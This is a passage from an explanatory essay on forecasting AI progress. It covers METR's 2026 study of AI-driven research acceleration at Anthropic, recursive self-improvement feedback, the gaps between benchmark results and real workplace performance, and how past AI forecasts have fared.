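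Even if the forecast was right, the gains would remain. After two years, horizons that double every 3.5 months would be about ten times longer than if they had doubled every seven, and later growth would start from that higher level.

The evidence since then mostly counts against a slowdown in 2026. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November. The ECI frontier shows no change in slope up to June, and OpenAI's internal version of the index was rising slightly faster than Epoch AI's.

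The November time horizon is less clear. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a seven-month doubling time predicts about 30 hours by November, close to the 27 hours METR measured. But METR used different tasks for the two measurements, so they aren't comparable. A doubling time fitted over several years can also obscure a change in the growth rate in the last few months. The forecast therefore looks too early, but it also covers 2027, so it isn't refuted.

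The forecaster may also have been right that gains from reinforcement learning would slow, but wrong about overall progress. OpenAI's models began to get better at predicting unseen text again with GPT-5.3, after almost three years of little change. Those gains come from pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, and could have made up for the slowdown.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The forecaster had said that progress could instead speed up if AI did part of the research. METR investigated this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Extracts published by Zvi describe the method. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for compute and staffing, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. METR then compared how fast Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen before and after October 2025.

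The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since that date. After weighing this with the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. According to Zvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the finding.

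METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the speed-up. AI helped mainly by assisting human researchers, and METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In informal polls they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

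METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of what Anthropic removed, including forecasts for future models, the analysis of several bottlenecks, and the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms. Outsiders would need this material to check the 80 per cent. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

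Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors might welcome a finding that its progress had doubled. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR accepts free use of their models.

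Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

Epoch AI's public scores show why other companies matter. The table compares Anthropic's best score with the best from any company, before and after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025.

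| | February 2024 to September 2025 | September 2025 to June 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 13 points a year | 22 points a year | 1.7 times |
| Best model from any company | 15 points a year | 18 points a year | 1.2 times |

These rates are rough because each depends on a single model at the start of the period and another at the end. Anthropic was three points behind OpenAI at the start of the second period and in the lead at the end, so some of its acceleration was catching up. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Comparing Anthropic's 22 points a year with the whole field's earlier 15 gives a speed-up of 1.5 times.

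The public scores leave out Anthropic's unreleased models, which strengthen METR's case. Zvi argues that the record of public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the normal pace. The newer internal models stayed on the faster trend, and including them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. However, the higher estimate depends on models that the public can't test.

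The index consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so METR may have overestimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at other work. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes lagged behind the models' practical effects.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training models, but companies also use compute to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this second kind matters. If AI helps researchers to produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

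pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose that AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and the company also doubles its research compute. The extra labour speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46 and the extra compute by 1.37, so together they double the pace. Measured in logarithms, AI's direct help accounts for 55 per cent of that speed-up, or less if the company has also hired more people. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is below 50 per cent. If AI's share of a doubling is 80 per cent, its help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, compared with 1.4 times if its share is 50 per cent.

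The disagreement is partly about how much of the progress to attribute to AI. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful, then AI also indirectly caused the progress that came from that compute. But a forecaster needs to know what would happen if the money ran out, and in that case only AI's direct help would remain.

Naam summarises an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, but leave open how much of it came from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works for OpenAI, reports a similar objection from sceptics, that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. That alone doesn't count against METR, because steady gains require inputs to multiply even when AI gives no help.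 The useful comparison is between spending growth before and after October 2025, but Anthropic redacted much of the information outsiders would need to make it.

In a survey, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 30 per cent of research compute slows progress by 15 per cent, and losing 40 per cent of research labour slows it by about 24 per cent. A researcher who would accept those trades must think the agents make the team about 1.2 or 1.3 times as fast. The question was hypothetical and the survey was at a different company, but the result is closer to Tadepalli's estimate than to METR's.

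Evidence on individual productivity is compatible with both estimates. The formula implies that AI would have to make research labour about 2.7 times as productive for progress to be 1.7 times as fast, or 1.9 times as productive for it to be 1.4 times as fast. In METR's July notes, Thomas Kwa argues that Anthropic's report of an eightfold increase in code per contributor implies that coding agents have more than doubled productivity. Todd, writing in the spring, cited Greenblatt's estimate of about 1.6 times.

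Todd suggested that the jump with Mythos Preview was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. METR's later findings make both explanations less likely, because several newer models continued the trend and training compute had not grown faster than before. AI has probably made Anthropic's research noticeably faster, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it caused most of the doubling.

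### Whether the acceleration could feed itself

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. It doesn't necessarily lead to an explosion in ability. Suppose that a new model makes research twice as fast, but the next improvement of the same size takes three times as much research because people and AI have already found the easier ideas. That improvement will take one and a half times as long as the last. The process speeds up by itself only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of further progress.

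In an essay for the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a strength of 1 is enough for that, the present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. In a simple model, an initial improvement of one unit leads to another 0.1 to 0.2 units, which lead to further improvement in the same proportion, and so on. The total is between 1.11 and 1.25 units, so the feedback adds at most a quarter to the initial improvement. At a strength of 1 or more, the total would grow without limit.

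Naam still expects very rapid progress and accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He relies partly on OpenAI data in which the rate at which AI completes research tasks without help is well below its benchmark results. He also cites an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research and development tasks, but completes none entirely by itself.

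Naam's estimate conflicts with METR's warning that further progress could bring even faster acceleration. METR found no significant bottleneck in the way, but only for the next 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and METR was not confident in the result. Both estimates concern the present strength of the feedback, which could rise as models take over more of the work, so forecasters should not treat Naam's 5 to 10 as a fixed distance.

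The parts of research that AI can't yet do would limit how much AI could speed up research overall. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* points out that building a model involves many kinds of specialist work, some harder to automate than others. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded without help at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If AI made 80 per cent of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would be only about 3.6 times faster. Making the automated part a hundred times faster would raise that to only 4.8. Automating the remaining fifth would matter far more, and could produce a sudden speed-up after a long period of modest gains.

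### Cuts in spending and deliberate slowdowns

Revenue pays for part of the growth in compute, and borrowing and investment have to cover the rest. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But the economist Robin Hanson writes in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that by November revenue had levelled off far below what would justify current spending, raising fears of a market crash and large cuts in AI development.

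A crash would not make existing models worse, and companies could keep using the chips they already had. If the crash stopped compute from growing, progress would probably continue at roughly the rate in the bottom row of the effective-compute example. Companies with large profits from other businesses might keep spending, so growth in the best score from any company could slow less than growth in the average score.

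Governments or AI companies could also slow progress on purpose. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's, that AI companies in democratic countries adopt common safety standards, and that countries coordinate globally. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary slowdown, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

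METR's study ended less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay, and companies had planned the models it examined well before September. The study's finding of rapid progress therefore doesn't show whether the essay's call had any effect. A voluntary agreement would be fragile, because a company that kept going could overtake the others.

The effect of a legal limit would depend on which input it restricted. Tadepalli thinks his analysis favours limits on research compute. In Greenblatt's formula, halving that compute would slow software progress by 27 per cent if nothing else changed. A limit on the size of training runs would leave researchers free to look for better algorithms, and its effect would shrink as they found them.

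On a chart of AI ability, a deliberate slowdown could look like a technical plateau. The difference would matter greatly for a forecast, because progress could speed up again if governments lifted a restriction or companies abandoned an agreement. To tell the two apart, a forecaster would need to check whether companies still had unused chips and promising experiments, and whether developers outside the agreement were still improving at the old rate.

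Companies could also slow the release of models without slowing research. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If companies held such models back for longer, public scores would level off while the best AI kept improving, and the next release would look like a sudden leap.

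## Why test results and performance at work diverge

A benchmark can measure progress accurately and still be a poor guide to how much of a job AI can do. METR has to give the same tasks to many models and have a computer mark the results, and little ordinary work fits those conditions. Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal may be unclear, and that colleagues can disagree about whether the result is good.

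In a benchmark, a model asked to fix a slow web page would get a copy of the code and a target speed. A programmer fixing the page at work might first have to find out which customers are complaining and ask a colleague why he wrote the code that way, then make the fix without bringing down the payments page.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, acknowledges many of these differences. None of its tasks involves working with or against anyone else, few penalise a single mistake, and the setting rarely changes unless the model changes it. The paper also rates every task of a minute or more on 16 kinds of "messiness". Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that none of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half, and thinks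 there is a strong case for treating this as METR's main result. Messiness lowered the scores, but Kwa and colleagues found that success was rising about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa replies to misreadings of the time horizon paper, which he co-wrote. He points out that developers can train models on any task a computer can grade, so models get the most practice on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. To avoid overestimating performance at work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies use for training.

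Many jobs also mix kinds of work on which AI's abilities differ widely. Kwa reports that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If a programming job includes an hour a day of clicking through unfamiliar programs, a longer time horizon for programming doesn't help AI do that part of the job.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new system, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is pⁿ.

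| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right would look nearly perfect on a test of single steps, but it would fail about 40% of 50-step tasks. Small improvements in accuracy therefore matter a great deal, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with the same chance of success.

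METR's results don't fit this simple model well. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, so its 80 per cent horizon would be nearly four hours, but METR measured 70 minutes. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in kind, so the agent fails some short tasks that it would nearly always complete if its failure rate were constant.

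The assumption of independence also fails when an agent can repair its mistakes. An agent that makes an error on 1 per cent of steps but corrects nine errors in ten does as well as one with 99.9 per cent accuracy, so its chance of completing the 200-step task rises from 13 to 82 per cent. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes an extreme case, in which four agents died 605 times but defeated the game's final dragon after 27 hours and thousands of dependent steps. KultureGeek's *Des agents IA de Google ont fini Minecraft tout seuls* cautions that this was a single game on the easy setting. Death in Minecraft is also obvious, and the agents could come back and try again.

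Mistakes in research are harder to notice and easier to build on. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both agents' papers. The agents had dropped promising ideas early, on the basis of poor or artificial data, and never substantially changed their approach. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults the authors later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents' mistakes were connected, since one bad decision on the first day shaped everything that followed.

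Errors with a common cause also make repeated attempts less useful. An agent with an independent 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five. But if it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, five attempts are no better than one. Even when an attempt succeeds, someone has to recognise which one it was.

### Reliability above 80 per cent

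Marcus calls reliability the key problem with generative AI, and objects that METR's best-known chart uses a success threshold of only 50 per cent. Kwa had already conceded that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more, because mistakes in them are costly and the results are hard to check.

Marcus also complains that there are no figures for 95 or 99 per cent success. According to Kwa, measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1 per cent of them faulty. If 2 per cent were impossible because of errors in the tasks, even a perfect model would score only 98 per cent, and its 99 per cent horizon would be measured as zero.

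A formula cannot supply the missing figure either. Fitting METR's curve to Opus 4.6's horizons at 50 and 80 per cent gives a 99 per cent horizon of 19 seconds. Assuming a constant chance of failure throughout a task, and starting from the same 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, gives ten minutes. The second estimate is more than thirty times the first, and no existing data can show which is closer to the truth.

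Kwa warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. A model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take a person longer.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

The clearest comparison between automatic grading and human judgement uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. As Epoch AI explains, a model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. One set of automated tests then checks whether the bug is gone, and another checks whether everything else still works.

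METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 code changes written by five AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They decided whether they would accept it into the project and, if not, gave the main reason.

Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of these. METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent approval counts as reaching 50 per cent of the human standard.

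Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points higher under automatic marking than under human review, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Some changes were rejected only because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others didn't properly fix the fault or broke other code.

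There is much less evidence that the gap was growing. Maintainers' approval rose more slowly than automatic scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR looked only at models that held the record when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one of the three projects, approval rose faster than automatic scores.

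METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit. The models had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems with style and conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, as one would expect if the weakness is fixable.

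The study covers a narrow kind of work, since the human repairs in its sample changed only about 17 lines of code on average. Its newest model is also more than a year old. The "about half" figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI-written code from late 2026 a maintainer would reject, though it is still a good reason not to take SWE-bench scores at face value.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

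AI companies have begun to publish how often their models succeed at tasks requested by the companies' own researchers. For its September 2026 post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the figures may exclude some of the work that is hardest to judge. The figures also count successes with human help, and over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

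OpenAI's November update gives success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Google DeepMind published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these charts to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. He finds that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer.

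Naam derived those time horizons of six and nine hours from ECI scores rather than measuring them directly. He used his rule of five points per doubling, so an error of five points would double or halve the gap.

The two sides may also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a task that METR counts as an hour could count as six minutes at OpenAI. Naam replies that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. But the factors multiply, so a tenfold difference in human speed would leave only about a threefold gap to explain at OpenAI and a fourfold gap at Google. OpenAI's September post doesn't specify whose working time it estimates, so the right correction could be anywhere from none to a factor of ten.

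Some Google employees question whether Argon's benchmark results match its real abilities, especially in programming, according to a Bloomberg report cited in iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. Others at the company think Google has caught up with its rivals.

### How fast performance at work is growing

Naam bases his claim that the gap is widening on OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon, which rose far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. Four months is a short period for this comparison. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon should have grown about 2.2-fold, so a modest error in the June or October measurement could hide most of that growth or show growth that didn't happen.

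The result also depends on the success rate. METR's formula can turn OpenAI's four published rates into rough horizons, if two-to-four-hour tasks count as 2.8 hours and four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At 50 per cent success, the horizon doubled about every five months, not far behind the benchmarks. At 80 per cent it hardly grew, as Naam found. But the 80 per cent figures come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any the four rates cover, so they are sensitive to small changes in those rates. If agents had succeeded at 32 per cent of the longer tasks in October instead of 35, the 80 per cent horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50 per cent horizon would change by only eight minutes. Naam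 had OpenAI's full charts, so his estimates should be steadier than these.

Changes in what people ask for can distort the trend further. In a study of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026 (*The Shift to Agentic AI*). OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* also describes users moving to harder tasks as Codex improved.

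Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose that in March agents complete 40 per cent of the easier two-to-four-hour tasks and 10 per cent of the harder ones. By October, both rates have risen by 20 percentage points. The table shows what happens to the overall rate if the share of easier tasks also changes.

| Share of easier tasks | Overall success in March | Overall success in October |
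|---|---|---|
| Falls from 80% to 40% | 34% | 42% |
| Stays at 60% | 28% | 48% |
| Rises from 40% to 80% | 22% | 54% |

The agents improve equally in every row, but the measured gain is 8, 20 or 32 points. OpenAI's figures understate progress if researchers delegated more ambitious work as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned which jobs suit an agent and stopped delegating the rest. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement might come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

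Success rates also vary with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. A shift from infrastructure tasks to communication tasks would raise the average even if no model improved.

How often an agent succeeds without help is also an imperfect measure of its usefulness. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. Yet Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. An agent that often needs steering can still save a researcher a lot of time.

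### Objections to METR's human times

Witkin goes further than Marcus or Naam and argues that METR's chart is almost worthless as evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. He criticises both the unrealistic tasks and the way the original study measured human working time. METR found its testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts and used about three successful attempts per task. It also paid by the hour, which gave people a reason to work slowly. But as Witkin mentions, METR offered bonuses for finishing quickly and successfully, so it isn't clear that the times are too long.

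Even if they are, the effect on the trend may be small. If every tester had taken twice as long as necessary, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would change only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. Kwa argues that even then the doubling time would barely change, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. But he admits that a consistent error in METR's estimates for the longest tasks could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025, as his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out.

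Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 task families in METR's main collection and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public questions. This exposure could affect the trend, because later models may have learned from more of that material. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by about 40 per cent when METR left out the public tasks, but even a distortion of that size is less than one of the roughly fifteen doublings in the series.

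Kwa defends the trend but not the individual horizons, and says he doesn't know whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half. Marcus calls extending the trend the "trillion pound baby fallacy," because a baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doing so until it leaves for college. His objection doesn't show that past growth in the horizons was mismeasured.

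### A gap in level and a gap in growth rate

When AI's performance at work trails its benchmark results, the delay stays fixed if both grow at the same rate and gets longer if performance at work grows more slowly. In the example below, the benchmark horizon starts at 8 hours and doubles every four months, while the horizon at work starts at 15 minutes, 1/32 as long.

| Months from now | Benchmark | Work, doubling every 4 months | Work, doubling every 8 months |
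|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 64 hours | 2 hours | 42 minutes |
| 24 | 512 hours | 16 hours | 2 hours |
| 36 | 4,096 hours | 128 hours | 5.7 hours |

If both horizons grow at the same rate, the horizon at work reaches 8 hours after 20 months, and the benchmark horizon stays 32 times as long. If the horizon at work grows at the slower rate, it takes 40 months to reach 8 hours, and after three years the benchmark horizon is more than 700 times as long.

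The 33-fold gap that Naam finds at OpenAI is about five doublings. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the gap would delay a forecast by a year and a half, or by about six months if human experts are ten times faster than METR's testers. His claim about slower growth would change a forecast far more, but it relies on four months of data from one company whose researchers may have been changing what they asked for.

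OpenAI could test that claim by keeping a sample of its researchers' requests from one month and giving the same requests to each new model. People could judge the work without knowing which model did it. Because the tasks would be fixed, any growth would have to come from the models and their harness, and OpenAI could compare it directly with the benchmark trend.

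## How past forecasts about AI have fared

Many forecasts about AI are too vague to score, but some gave a date and an outcome that anyone could check. These forecasters mostly judged from what AI could not yet do, relied on expert opinion, or extended a trend.

### Judging from what AI could not yet do

Vitor judged AI by its weaknesses and lost his bet about image models. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, used similar reasoning in a bet about self-driving cars and won.

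In 2010 the writer Ryan Avent thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. Lee (2010), in *A Bet*, wagered $500 against him. Lee would win unless, on the daughter's sixteenth birthday in 2026, a person without a driving licence could get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, nap, and wake up there three or four hours later. The trip had to be legal, the car had to be generally available to buy or hire, and nobody could help guide it from inside or remotely.

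Google's test cars still needed a person to take over in tricky situations, and Lee doubted that they could handle fog, rain or ice. He thought the cars would improve steadily, but that turning a prototype into a product would take longer than people expected. He also predicted that manufacturers would fear lawsuits and that timid regulators would delay approval beyond 2026. He thought sixteen years might be enough to overcome either the technical or the legal obstacles, but that the legal debate would start in earnest only once the cars were nearly as safe as human drivers.

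Lee won the bet in March 2026. He revisited it with Avent on his podcast, *AI Summer*, and the episode notes describe Lee as "right for the wrong reasons". Regulation had been less of an obstacle than he expected, while logistics and many rare road situations had been more of one. The choice of route also helped Lee. Waymo had offered driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix since 2020, so Avent might have won a bet about a ride across that city.

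Some forecasts about AI can't be scored. Andrew Ng wrote in *AGI Progress Report* that the past year's progress was one year of "what might be a 50- or 100-year journey". Because he wrote "might", even AGI in 2030 would not strictly contradict him.

### Experts who expected too much

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He and his colleagues had written programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and he expected similar success with the rest of human work. But people had already translated those problems into symbols for the computer, so the programs' success didn't show how hard it would be for a machine to recognise a cup or clear a table. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat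 the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. Hinton was extrapolating from rapid progress in image recognition. Radiologists also advise other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and carry out some procedures, so a program that reads scans well can do only part of the job. Hinton later said he had been thinking only of image analysis.

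Several forecasts about self-driving cars were for 2020. Elon Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road that year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and another sceptic promised to eat the cars if this happened. Brooks also recalls that Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, once hoped driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence.

Computational Complexity's *What happened to self driving cars* (2021) looks back on a similar expectation from 2014, that self-driving cars would be commonplace by 2020. Cars could already nearly drive themselves on motorways, but they struggled in situations where drivers and pedestrians work out without speaking who goes first. Engineers also had to allow for how people would react, since some will step in front of a car if they know it always stops.

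A more demanding bet is still open. In Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Jeff Atwood announces that he has bet the programmer John Carmack $10,000 that no fully autonomous car will be commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. For Carmack to win, the car must handle all driving under all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies, so a taxi service limited to certain districts would not count.

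### Panels that expected too little

Groups of forecasters have more often underestimated AI, at least on tests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores by June 2022 on benchmarks including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to genetics. The best model at the time scored about 7 per cent on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent, and the result was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU they expected 57.1 per cent, and the result was 67.5 per cent. They overestimated progress on only one of the project's tests, which measured whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately altered pictures.

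A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each question. QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

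| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four errors are not independent, because better language models raise scores on all four tests. The forecasters also weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

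The experts thought AI progress was more likely, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. People's short-term accuracy had no clear relationship with their views on long-term risks, so the results can't show whose warnings about AI to believe.

The largest known underestimate concerns mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who foresaw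 such progress. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd also took part in LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. He forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94 per cent that September. He expected AI to score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 per cent on the test's hard problems by 2030.

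Todd chose which questions to discuss, so his article is not a full score for the panel, but his explanation of his own errors is useful. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted a rate halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that on an exponential trend, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is the same size as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

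### Extending a trend

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the median forecast of the whole group did no better than the trend rule. But many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. The result is a good reason to start a forecast from the trend, but it is weak evidence that trends in AI will hold.

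In late 2025 a forum user called Nikola asked METR staff how long the best 50 per cent time horizon would be at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68 per cent chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29 per cent chance that it would exceed 32, which implies a median a little above 20 hours. Only twelve people answered the first question and ten the second. About half were technical researchers.

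One reader thought these forecasts were far above the trend. The leading model in METR's data then had a horizon of under three hours. By the end of 2026, that would grow to about 10 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 26 hours if it doubled every four months, the faster trend of early 2025.

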